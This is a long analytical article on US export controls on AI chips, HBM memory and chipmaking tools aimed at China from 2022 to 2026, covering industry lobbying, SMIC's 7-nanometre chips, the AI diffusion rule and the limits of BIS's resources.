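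The ban did give Huawei customers among private Chinese companies, as Nvidia says. Beijing's earlier plans don't explain why those companies would buy Chinese chips while Nvidia's were better and available. But the equipment controls limited how many good chips Huawei could make for them.

Sullivan's favourite comparison is with Tesla, which he says entered the Chinese market and strengthened the companies that now compete with it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that more than 95 per cent of the parts for Tesla's Shanghai factory come from within China, and that the suppliers Tesla helped to develop now serve its rivals. But Tesla built a factory and trained workers in China, while Nvidia sells finished chips made in Taiwan, from which a buyer learns much less. The comparison fits the toolmakers better, since their engineers work inside Chinese factories.

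### Two ways of dealing with officials

A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia had hurt its own case. "They wanted no line to be drawn," the official said. With a different approach, the official added, the company might have had more say in where the line was drawn. Five people said that in private meetings Nvidia's representatives often dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed. Nvidia disputed claims that smugglers were getting its chips into China, and Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A spokesperson argued that commercial chips were no more of a security threat than jetliners or pickup trucks.

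The toolmakers accepted that there would be controls and argued about their scope. One person familiar with their discussions with the administration called this "a very smart game". By cooperating up to a point, they convinced many officials that narrow, targeted rules could work, and they kept "a ton of business in China". The same person thought officials may have been wrong to agree.

Neither judgement comes from a neutral observer. The Commerce official was arguing against Nvidia, and the person who praised the toolmakers' tactics seems to have wanted stricter rules. Cooperation also had limits, as BIS later penalised Applied Materials over sales to SMIC that the company blamed on a "misunderstanding" of the rules, according to Kharon, which researches sanctions and trade risks.

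The results also differed in large part because the products did. Officials who wanted to spare factories making older chips had to leave a large market for chipmaking machines open. They had no similar reason to spare an AI chip as powerful as the A100, so Nvidia would have struggled to keep it on sale even if it had been tactful. But the limit for weaker chips was negotiable in 2023, when Commerce itself reportedly wanted to allow something close to the A800. A company willing to discuss numbers might have gained more on that limit.

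## The 2024 round: chipmaking tools, memory and Huawei's factories

In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei unveiled the Mate 60 Pro, a smartphone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. The October 2022 rule had tried to keep Chinese factories from making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune described the new chip as generations ahead of where Washington had hoped to stop China. The first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from foreign foundries in 2020, but SMIC could now partly replace them.

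In April 2024 Raimondo told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States", which she took as a sign that the controls were working. She was right about the gap, but SMIC had still passed the limit BIS set for Chinese factories. Estevez said SMIC had "potentially" violated US law, and by that spring the administration was considering blacklisting Chinese companies it suspected could make chips for Huawei.

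### How SMIC reached 7 nanometres

SMIC had no EUV machine, so it used older DUV machines, which can print features of about 36 nanometres in one exposure. To get finer lines, a factory prints one set, etches it into the wafer and then prints a second set in the gaps, which roughly halves the spacing. It can repeat this for the densest layers. A few rounds are enough to make a 7-nanometre chip, because the name no longer describes the size of any feature.

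The method, called multi-patterning, is expensive because every extra round takes more machine time and risks spoiling the chip. Estevez said in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology* on 14 January 2025 that a company working for profit would fail with it at this level, but that a subsidised one could make "a lot of chips at low yields", meaning that many chips on each wafer don't work.

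Gregory Allen, who was interviewing him, had heard from someone in contact with Huawei's suppliers that only 20 per cent of the chips from SMIC's AI line were usable in November 2024, and that a lack of deposition and etching machines was limiting its output. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but the shortage makes technical sense because each round of multi-patterning needs more deposition and etching. BIS could therefore still limit SMIC's output of advanced chips even after SMIC had the DUV machines.

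### Neighbours and sister companies

The controls on factories depended partly on what a factory made. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company could buy American machines for a building that made older chips and produce advanced ones next door. According to a letter of 4 December 2024 from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the research firm SemiAnalysis had found that SMIC used a "wafer bridge" to connect a plant under strict licensing to one under looser terms. If wafers can cross between buildings during production, machines in the less restricted building can help make chips that BIS meant to stop in the other.

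The Entity List had a different weakness. It names organisations, so a newly founded company is not on it. In December 2022 BIS listed PXW Semiconductor, a Shenzhen chipmaker, because it might pass goods to a company already on the list. Two years later several related companies could still buy American machines.

The House Select Committee on the CCP had named three of them in a letter to Raimondo on 16 October 2024: SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn Qingdao. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote that a Shenzhen government investment company controlled PXW and SwaySure, and that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure. They believed the same investor backed Pengxinxu.

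Some of the two congressmen's evidence was poor. The letter cites posts on a Chinese web forum and a question-and-answer site as evidence of SwaySure's research links with Huawei. SwaySure's shared ownership with PXW was a better argument, because it suggested that the reason for listing PXW applied to SwaySure too. The congressmen also complained that long negotiations with allies were letting Huawei stockpile machines.

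### High-bandwidth memory

BIS responded on 2 December 2024 with two linked rules. One added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The other, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), covered chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, the memory used in AI chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside an AI processor to supply it with data faster. BIS wrote that almost all advanced AI chips for data centres use HBM, and that faster processors need faster memory to reach their full capability. Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so without it Huawei could get a processor from SMIC and still be unable to build a competitive AI chip.

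The rule measures memory much as the October 2023 rule measured processors:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack with an area of 100 square millimetres, for example, crosses the limit when it delivers more than 200 gigabytes per second. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS again divided by area so that designers couldn't avoid the control by switching to smaller stacks.

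The control also covers foreign-made HBM, through the foreign direct product rule that BIS had written for AI chips in 2022. This was essential because the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's supply. License applications from Chinese companies face a presumption of denial, while foreign companies operating in China can generally expect approval. A separate exemption lets American and allied companies send less advanced HBM, below a density of 3.3, to packaging plants in China owned by American or allied companies. The senders must track every stack and report any discrepancy they can't resolve.

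BIS left out memory already packaged with a processor, such as the HBM in Nvidia's H20, because it considered the limits on the processor sufficient. To try to prevent evasion, it still controlled HBM attached to a simple interface chip, even if the supplier called the result a processor.

BIS also changed its definition of an advanced memory factory. The old definition set an 18-nanometre threshold for the spacing of a chip's features. A company could stay above that threshold and still fit more memory into the same space by using compact cells or stacking. The new definition covers factories making chips with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or more than 0.288 gigabits of memory per square millimetre. A Chinese factory that stacks older memory chips to make HBM can therefore count as advanced.

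Companies did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December, which gave buyers four weeks to buy legally. BIS had repeatedly refused to publish draft rules because buyers would use the notice to stockpile.

### The tools and the single chip

The new equipment controls covered 24 types of machine, including those for etching, deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS's announcement. They also covered three types of software, including some that lets less advanced machines produce advanced chips. That part of the rule addressed how SMIC had reached 7 nanometres. Estevez said in January 2025 that the December rule as a whole was a response to multi-patterning.

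BIS also wrote two new foreign direct product rules for equipment. The first applies to China as a whole, and the second to organisations that BIS marks with "footnote 5" on the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 16 such organisations at the start, nine of them new to the list.

| | Countrywide rule | Footnote 5 rule |
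|---|---|---|
| Applies if the supplier knows that | the machine is going to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | a marked organisation is a party to the deal, or will make, buy or order equipment containing the item |
| Machines | advanced types that already needed a licence when they came from the United States | many other chipmaking machines and parts |
| Main exemption | suppliers in countries on a BIS list, or with equivalent controls, unless a Chinese company owns them | generally, countries on the same list |

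Both rules reach far into the supply chain. Suppose a toolmaker in a country without an exemption builds a cleaning machine for a marked Chinese factory. The machine has no American parts, and its only electronic component is a control chip from a Taiwanese foundry. If the foundry made that chip with American tools, the whole machine falls under US export law. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to assume the rule applied to any listed machine containing a chip, unless they could show otherwise before shipping.

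The exemption removed much of this effect. After months of bargaining, Japan and the Netherlands were on the exempt list, so Tokyo Electron and ASML could generally keep selling under their own governments' licences. BIS explained that the exempted governments belonged to international export control agreements and had their own legal power to control the machines. They didn't have to use that power on every machine the rule covered.

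BIS also promised case-by-case review of applications to supply a marked factory if an uncontrolled foreign machine could do the same job. This was a concession to American toolmakers, which had long complained of losing such sales to foreign rivals.

Most of the 140 new names on the Entity List were Chinese toolmakers. Estevez put their number at 120 and said the aim was to deny them parts for copying foreign machines. The additions also included chip factories and investment companies. Naming factories partly met an old industry request for BIS to identify the ones exporters should avoid.

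China retaliated by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

### The dispute over Huawei's factories

All three companies in the October letter were among the new names. Toolmakers had tried to prevent or soften such listings, and officials disagree about how close they came. The main account is a Washington Post report by Ellen Nakashima and Eva Dou from 2 December 2024, reprinted in Stars and Stripes. Two US officials told the newspaper that toolmakers had lobbied to relax the new controls on Huawei's factories and that Commerce was receptive. They said the attempt failed after the White House and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense objected. A third official said that industry lobbying "was not part of the interagency calculus".

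All three are anonymous, and the report doesn't name their departments. Their statements may conflict less than they seem to. If companies persuaded Commerce, its officials could have presented the argument to the other departments as their own, and someone in those meetings might never have heard lobbying mentioned. The two officials' version resembles the 2023 dispute over the A800, when the White House and the other agencies reportedly also overruled Commerce. That makes it more believable, although some of the same people may have been sources for both stories.

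Estevez has not given his own account of this dispute. In January 2025 he said that he talked to chip companies all the time and that national security was his "North Star". He also said that hurting a company so badly that it stopped innovating would itself be a security risk. He could therefore have favoured a milder rule for security reasons rather than to help the toolmakers. He recalled Sunday-afternoon calls in which he, Raimondo and Sullivan discussed "the minutia of the parameter" in a rule.

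The toolmakers may have had more success keeping other factories off the list. According to The Washington Post, the administration considered listing more plants but left some off after pressure from allies and American industry. These included several that SMIC had built since Trump put the company on the Entity List in 2020. The administration also left off ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), one of China's largest memory makers, which was trying to develop HBM.

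Allen called the controls "weaker than what the United States should have done". He couldn't see why BIS would extend the foreign direct product rule to a machine with a single relevant chip and then exempt so many of the factories that buy such machines. In his view, the United States had announced that it would cut China off, then left so many gaps that it suffered almost all the drawbacks for "only a fraction of the benefits". He did not oppose the policy itself, and six weeks later he told Estevez that SMIC's shortage of machines was "a phenomenal outcome".

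His criticism is strongest for foreign-made machines, because the footnote 5 rule applies only to organisations marked with that footnote. The omission mattered less for American machines, because a supplier still needed a licence if it knew that an unlisted factory made advanced chips, and the new memory definition made CXMT's plants more likely to count as such factories. But with a listing, suppliers would not have had to find out what each building produced, and they could not have claimed not to know.

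Moolenaar's letter of 4 December welcomed the HBM controls and the listing of Huawei's factories, but accused BIS of creating loopholes. Its complaints vary in strength:

- **Different terms for each factory.** SMIC's Beijing plant faced a presumption of denial, while its Shanghai plant had an exception for equipment designed for 200-millimetre wafers. Advanced factories use 300-millimetre wafers, so this exception fits the policy of sparing older chips.
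- **Exceptions for SwaySure and Pengxinxu.** The letter says that both could still get certain types of American technology. The Washington Post reported that they faced a presumption of denial but could apply for exceptions.
- **A new licence exemption for restricted factories.** It lets a listed factory that makes only older chips buy older equipment. One organisation qualified at first. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm every year that the factory isn't using the machines for advanced chips.
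- **Connected buildings.** The letter says that BIS created a loophole for factories joined by bridges or tunnels.

The letter's last complaint, as worded, doesn't match the rule. If a building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips, BIS tells exporters to treat both as a single advanced facility. An exporter can avoid this only by showing that the building it supplies isn't involved in making those chips, and BIS directs it to ask for an official opinion. This is stricter than treating the buildings separately but weaker than a flat ban.

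Moolenaar's more general point is harder to answer. A policy that names one factory at a time leaves the next one uncovered until officials identify it. BIS listed PXW in 2022, and within two years Congress was asking it to list companies related to PXW. In the December rule, BIS tried to help by warning exporters about new customers whose managers or orders came from a company already on the list.

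### Checks on foundries

In October 2024, while BIS was finishing the December rule, news broke that Taiwan's TSMC may have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, The Wire China reports. Foreign foundries had needed a licence to supply Huawei since 2020, but a foundry may not realise it needs one if the customer submitting the design hides the real buyer.

BIS published a rule about this on 16 January 2025, four days before Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described it as a response to public requests for clearer procedures and didn't mention TSMC in its summary. The rule puts the burden of proof on foundries and the companies that package and test chips, which can no longer rely on an unvetted designer's statement that its chip is for something harmless. They must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips for data centres, unless an approved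 or authorised designer ordered them or the companies can show otherwise by a route the rule allows.

### How the diffusion rule was meant to work

Three days earlier, BIS had released a far broader measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. The October 2023 rule had already required licences for exports to more than 40 countries that might pass chips on to China. The diffusion rule would have extended licensing to the whole world, with different terms for different groups of countries.

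Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the rule aimed to limit what adversaries could use to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. It covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced AI models. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it, so Estevez wanted them protected at data centres abroad.

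For countries under the restrictions, the terms depended on how many chips a buyer wanted. Estevez said that a small customer, such as a bank building its own servers, could buy up to 1,700 chips without a licence. If they were H100s, their combined total processing performance would be about 27 million. Larger buyers had several other routes:

- They could apply for an ordinary licence.
- They could go through vetting and become an approved data centre operator.
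- They could rely on an agreement between their government and Washington.
- They could work with one of the large American cloud companies, which had rules of their own.

Vetted operators had to protect their buildings and networks and control who used their chips remotely. Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that the main purpose was never to reduce the number of chips. He said a vetted company in a country with an agreement could quickly get "more chips than anyone really would need". By his account, Washington was using access to chips to impose security standards on foreign data centres.

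### Doubts inside and outside government

Estevez supported the rule and thought it "laid out a good methodology", but he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors", which he didn't name. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, told The Wire China that the more American technology there is in the world, the more likely some of it is to reach China. But he said restrictions can create gaps in the market that Chinese companies "could theoretically fill in". He said both parties saw diversion to China as the bigger danger at the end of 2024.

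That judgement depended on what China could sell. If SMIC could barely supply Huawei, no Chinese company had many AI chips to offer Saudi Arabia, and the United States could be strict with little risk of buyers turning to Chinese suppliers. That risk would grow as Chinese production improved, so a rule that made sense in January 2025 might need loosening later.

Nvidia attacked the rule immediately. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Nvidia had much more at stake than in earlier rounds because the rule affected its sales almost everywhere. The complaint about secrecy also applied to most of the other chip controls, which BIS had issued without publishing drafts. The complaint about length was fair, and Estevez himself joked that 250-page rules were paying for lawyers' big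 houses. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* reports that allies and outside experts also objected to the rule's vague language and doubted whether BIS could enforce it.

The timing made the rule easy to attack. Asked in January 2025 why BIS was hurrying, Estevez said that a new administration could lose months getting oriented and that most of the pending rules had bipartisan support. He made an exception for the diffusion rule, which he called "massive", and said a 120-day period would give the new team plenty of time to adjust it.

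### What became of the rule

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in May 2025 that the rule "must go" because it hindered legitimate sales to the rest of the world. Commerce announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

The Trump administration did not rescind the rule that day, though many accounts say it did. Estevez said in his 2026 interview that officials had "just announced they weren't going to enforce it" and that it was "still on the books". GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision dated 12 May 2026. Commerce had confirmed to GAO that it had only begun repealing the rule. BIS had sent a final rule to the White House for review in February and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security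 News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

His statement is now out of date. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS kept both the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and an exemption for chip manufacturing. It restored the older licence requirements for countries where it feared diversion and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for American companies operating in those five.

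The new rule also deals with the rented computing power that had worried Estevez. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million in total processing performance, equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Treasury, the most outspoken sceptic of the chip controls in 2021, wrote this rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

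## Why the controls were tightened every year

BIS released large rounds of controls on 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024, and the second and third were partly repairs to earlier ones. It took longer to deal with Chinese companies renting restricted chips in foreign data centres than with most other gaps. In October 2023 it asked the public how to stop this, and it took three years to write a rule.

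The administration presented the yearly tightening as a schedule, but that doesn't explain why the rules needed so much repair. Raimondo told reporters on a call the day before the second round that the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. She wanted them to keep pace with innovation and with attempts to get around them. The next round came thirteen and a half months later.

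### Redesigned chips and missing information

Nvidia announced the A800 in November 2022, about a month after the first rule, and BIS banned it in October 2023. WIRED explains the later rounds mainly as responses to products and practices that used gaps in the rules. The A800 explains much of what the second round contained but not its timing, because BIS left the chip on sale for eleven months. The third round restricted memory and chipmaking equipment but not the H20, Nvidia's next redesign, so the H20 doesn't explain that round.

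Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, attributes the yearly updates to a lack of information. She told The Wire China that what officials knew "changed over the time and resulted in the need to constantly update." SMIC's 7-nanometre chip showed in 2023 how much a Chinese factory could do with older machines, which supports her explanation, but it is less convincing for memory. The A100 already used high-bandwidth memory in 2022, and CSIS says this memory is more than 130 times faster than the traditional kind. Officials could have found this out before the first rule, but they concentrated on processors.

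Technical progress also had less effect than Raimondo's promise implies. The best chips improved greatly between 2022 and 2024, but BIS kept its main limit on chip performance at 4,800 because it wanted the gap between those chips and China's to grow. It instead changed what the rules measured and which machines, companies and countries they covered.

### A plan to revise, and partners who moved slowly

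According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, officials deliberately chose to update the controls "gradually and annually" instead of setting them once, though it doesn't say when they decided this. Within weeks of the first rule, Estevez had made clear that more controls were coming, as Jordan Schneider recalled a year later in ChinaTalk's *How Oct 7 Went Down, AI Avatars, Farewell My Concubine*. So officials expected further rounds from the start, although the yearly timetable may have come later.

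Interim final rules suited this approach because BIS could correct each one in the next round. In October 2023 it asked for comments on the new chip limits, the definition of a supercomputer and how to determine where a company is headquartered.

BIS refused to publish drafts because Chinese buyers would use the warning to stockpile. But when Raimondo promised yearly updates, she gave those buyers a more general warning that they might soon lose access to anything still on sale.

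Disagreements inside the government also favoured small steps. Carnegie says that the departments' long debate and the companies' lobbying made the rollout more cautious. Raimondo told reporters in 2023 that "we don't want to be more restrictive than necessary", and a department that starts with narrow controls will have to tighten them whenever a gap appears. Former officials have not said what they gave up in 2022, so it is hard to tell which later controls had been proposed and rejected in an earlier round. The known dispute over a chip like the A800 shows only that bargaining took months.

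The need for allied cooperation explains the pace of the equipment controls better than the pace of the chip controls. BIS needed Dutch and Japanese help to make the equipment controls work, and it spent months in 2024 negotiating the exemptions in the December rule. In October 2023, an official would not tell reporters whether any ally would match the new restrictions, saying only that "we have been talking to our allies all through this process". BIS could have banned the A800 chip earlier without the allies, because it already had the legal power to do so.

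### Diplomacy with Beijing in 2023

The administration developed the second round of controls while it was trying to repair relations with China. In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. China then cut off most official contact. The table shows the recovery, as Carnegie describes it, alongside the main steps on technology.

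| Date in 2023 | Diplomacy | Technology restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May | Sullivan meets Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Vienna | |
| 18–19 June | Blinken visits Beijing | |
| 29 June | | Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) reports that broader chip limits are under consideration |
| 6–9 July | Yellen visits Beijing | |
| 9 August | | Biden orders limits on American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI |
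| 27–30 August | Raimondo visits Beijing and Shanghai | |
| 17–19 September | Sullivan meets Wang in Malta | |
| 17 October | | BIS releases the October 2023 rule |
| 15 November | Biden and President Xi Jinping meet near San Francisco | |

Schneider argued in October 2023 that, since the balloon affair, the administration had turned away from the most aggressive version of its technology policy to put "a floor" under relations with China. When he asked Kurt Campbell, the NSC's coordinator for Asia, where things stood a year after the first rule, Campbell did not mention the controls as key to staying ahead of China.

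The timing gives some support to the idea that diplomacy delayed the rule. The press reported in late June that new limits were close, but the rule appeared only after four senior Americans had met their Chinese counterparts. However, Biden signed the investment order between Yellen's trip and Raimondo's, so the visits did not block every tough measure. BIS also released the rule four weeks before Biden met Xi, and an administration that put diplomacy first would probably have waited. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* judged at the time that the rule was unlikely to disturb the meeting, because it carried out the aims of the first rule. Diplomacy may have delayed the rule by a few months, but the chip companies were lobbying for delay in the same weeks, and no published account separates the two effects.

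After Kamala Harris lost the November 2024 election, some officials felt freer to act, because China was preparing for a trade war with Trump and had less reason to retaliate against a departing government. One described it as being "like a child pushing buttons in the elevator". Biden met Xi for the last time on 16 November, China released three American prisoners in a swap on 27 November, and BIS released the December rule five days later. Nobody has said that officials waited for either event, and the talks with the allies may explain the date just as well.

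### Pressure from Congress

Members of both parties wanted the administration to go further. On 28 July 2023 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP, the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to Raimondo that companies had found legal ways around the first rule. The rule limited the speed of links between chips to 600 gigabytes per second, and they asked her to lower that limit far enough to prevent "clever engineering". They also asked her to consider stopping Chinese companies from renting computing power.

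BIS went beyond the letter's first request by dropping the link-speed test altogether. A lower limit would have caught the A800, but Nvidia could then have slowed the chip's link again. On rented computing power, BIS did less than the letter suggested and only asked for comments.

Officials had been arguing over the 2023 limits for months, and Axios had reported the plan four weeks before the letter, so The Wire China's claim that BIS "dutifully complied" with Republican demands for more controls is too strong for that year. The committee's influence is clearer in 2024, when BIS listed all three of the Huawei-linked companies the committee had named in October.

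The harshest criticism came from Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He had welcomed the October 2023 rules, saying they would "move the ball forward". But on 7 December he published a review of BIS and accused it of allowing "a virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies under the Communist Party's control, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023) adds that he thought BIS approved sensitive exports too readily and was reluctant to punish violations.

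*Export control reforms sought by key lawmaker*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports his figure that nearly 98 per cent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List went without a licence in 2020. Many listed items need a licence only for certain countries or uses, so the figure shows how little the rules required before Biden took office. It does not measure how strictly BIS judged the applications it received.

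The review came too late to influence the second round, but in it a leading Republican sided with Sullivan's staff in one of the administration's internal disputes. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* reports that the review relied heavily on Stephen Coonen, a former Defense Department export control official, and said that the White House had "rightly" taken more control over BIS.

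Congress was less willing to provide money. Raimondo asked for a larger BIS budget in her speech of 2 December 2023. Four days later Gallagher, McCaul and Elise Stefanik, another senior House Republican, said that Commerce should strengthen the controls first (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls*, 2023). They were asking BIS, a small bureau, to write and enforce more rules before it could hire more people.

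### A small bureau with a growing job

BIS received $191 million in both 2023 and 2024 to cover controls on all dual-use products and all destinations, including the large new programme against Russia. Biden asked for $223 million for 2025. Estevez told Congress in March 2024 that the budget for core export control work had "remained essentially flat since 2010" after inflation, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024).

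GAO, by contrast, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Prices rose by about a third over those years, so funding grew by roughly half in real terms. Both sets of figures could be right, because Estevez was counting from an earlier year and included only what he considered core work. About 60 per cent of the increase GAO found came in 2022 and 2023, when the government was already introducing the new controls.

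BIS still had few resources for the task. Kevin Wolf told a House subcommittee in May 2023 that it needed "at least a doubling" of its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). Estevez has given figures ranging from 150 to about 200 for the number of enforcement agents. The bureau had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By 2026, it had two officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS carried out a record 1,500 checks worldwide on how foreign buyers were using American goods, covering everything it controlled.

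The data systems were also poor. Estevez said staff had to pull information by hand "because I don't have Google for answering the questions that I need answered".

These limits affected how BIS could write rules. Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he couldn't tell how a Chinese buyer would use a chip, and that a "technological cut line" was therefore "way more effective", according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Eztevez asks Hill for funds to meet workload*. His reason was China's policy of military-civil fusion, not a shortage of staff, but a numerical limit also suits a bureau with few investigators. An exporter can compare a chip's specifications with the rule, and no American officer has to inspect a data centre in Beijing. However, designers can also use the published number to keep a chip just below the limit, which created more drafting work for BIS.

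The two rules of October 2023 ran to 295 and 141 pages, and the specialists who wrote them also had to answer hundreds of points from the public. The bureau was probably too small to produce such rules much more often than once a year, though no former official has given this as the reason for the yearly updates.

To list companies by name, someone has to find out who owns and runs them. Estevez told The Wire China that he preferred this to listing all majority-owned affiliates automatically, since BIS had "the capability and the capacity to do that homework ourselves". That is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress in 2024. BIS also took two years after listing PXW to list the three companies related to it.

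BIS relied on exporters to help enforce the controls. Its December 2024 rule added eight warning signs that exporters had to look for, according to CSIS. CSIS also cites reports of smuggled orders worth more than $100 million, some of which included complete servers.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have strengthened enforcement. He also said the government hired probably more than a thousand people for AI work across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. That is more than BIS's entire staff, which suggests the White House could find staff for AI when it prioritized it, although BIS depended on Congress for a larger budget.

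The Wire China reported that by September 2025 at least 30 per cent of the bureau's staff who worked on export control policy and licences had left, through cuts and resignations. The bureau's current head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that penalties before Trump's return had been "anemic" and that BIS had been "rubber-stamping" licences (Kessler 2026). He was defending his own record and a budget request for $450 million, up from $235 million the year before. According to Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027*, the money would pay for nearly 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that fines would cover the cost of the agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

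### What Buchanan would have done sooner

Buchanan thinks stricter rules in 2022 might have avoided the repairs that made up so much of the later work. He told ChinaTalk that he would "love mulligans" (second attempts) on the technical limits, and he named three changes.

He would have used the 2023 measure, performance density, from the beginning, which would have caught the A800 and H800 before Nvidia could sell them. BIS could have done that more simply by leaving out the link condition, since both chips were above 4,800. Either way, Nvidia would probably have designed something like the H20 a year earlier, and Chinese developers would have spent that year buying a chip with less than a sixth of the H800's processing power. That difference would have mattered to DeepSeek, which has said that it trained V3, the model on which it built its January 2025 release, on 2,048 H800s.

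He would also have controlled high-bandwidth memory earlier. This looks feasible, because three companies made practically all of it in 2023: SK Hynix with 53 per cent of the market, Samsung with 38 and the American company Micron with 9. CSIS reports that Huawei's best AI processors relied on memory from Samsung, and Chinese companies had not yet mastered that generation. A ban in 2022 would have had little immediate effect, since SMIC could make few advanced processors to go with the memory. Mainly, it would have stopped Chinese companies from stockpiling memory for the next two years.

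The third and most drastic change would have been to apply the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment and "essentially blanket ban" it, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. Buchanan described this as more aggressive and "probably one option," but did not say outright that he would have chosen it.

The best argument for it is that Chinese factories bought chipmaking equipment between rounds, when another round was widely expected. Schneider, who was interviewing him, mentioned a chart in which exports of this equipment to China doubled after the controls began. The Reuters figures for the five largest toolmakers show a smaller rise, from about $23 billion in 2022 to $38 billion in 2024.

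But these totals include machines for older chips, which the administration meant to leave on sale. A blanket ban on advanced machines alone would have left much of that trade untouched. Stopping it would have required a ban on all the machines, which would have hurt factories that make chips for cars and household goods and abandoned the "small yard" approach. American officials would also have had to enforce this wider ban against Dutch and Japanese companies without their governments' help, when BIS had about 200 agents.

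Buchanan says that most of the policy has held up well and that he would mainly have done "even more, even faster". He was always among those who wanted the strictest controls, so hindsight has mostly reinforced that view.

### The case for restraint

Sullivan's main argument against moving faster is that American restraint kept China's retaliation mild. He told The Wire China that Trump's 145 per cent tariffs in 2025, by contrast, "communicated no restraint" and left Chinese leaders feeling that they had to hit back hard.

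Carnegie also found that China reacted mildly to the restrictions of 2023 and 2024. It gives some of the credit to Sullivan's private meetings with Wang. Sullivan could use them to explain what Washington was planning and where it had chosen not to go further, at a time when BIS was keeping its drafts secret from American companies. But China's economy was also weakening in those years, which gave its leaders another reason to avoid a fight.

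Nobody knows how Beijing would have responded to a blanket equipment ban in October 2022, but the risk of retaliation was serious because the United States depended on Chinese rare earths. Tightening the controls gradually avoided a crisis over rare earths at the time. It also gave China several years and repeated warnings to prepare its own controls, and the administration did not use those years to build enough supply elsewhere. Restraint was therefore a sounder choice in 2022 than in 2024, when the United States should have been less dependent on China.

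### "A fool's errand"

Raimondo seemed to question the whole effort in December 2024, the month her department issued its third round of controls. "Trying to hold China back is a fool's errand," she told The Wall Street Journal. She called export controls "speed bumps", according to WIRED. Tom's Hardware's *Holding back China's chipmaking progress is a fool’s errand* reports that she also said the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls" and that the only way to beat China was to stay ahead of it through innovation.

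In October 2023 Raimondo had said the new rules would "significantly slow" China's development of the most advanced AI. The statements are compatible if she thought controls could delay China but not stop it. Estevez interprets her that way, and says they both believed "there's a time limit on how good these controls are going to be". Raimondo was also defending subsidies she had helped get through Congress and that Trump had attacked, so she had a reason to rank the subsidies above the controls.

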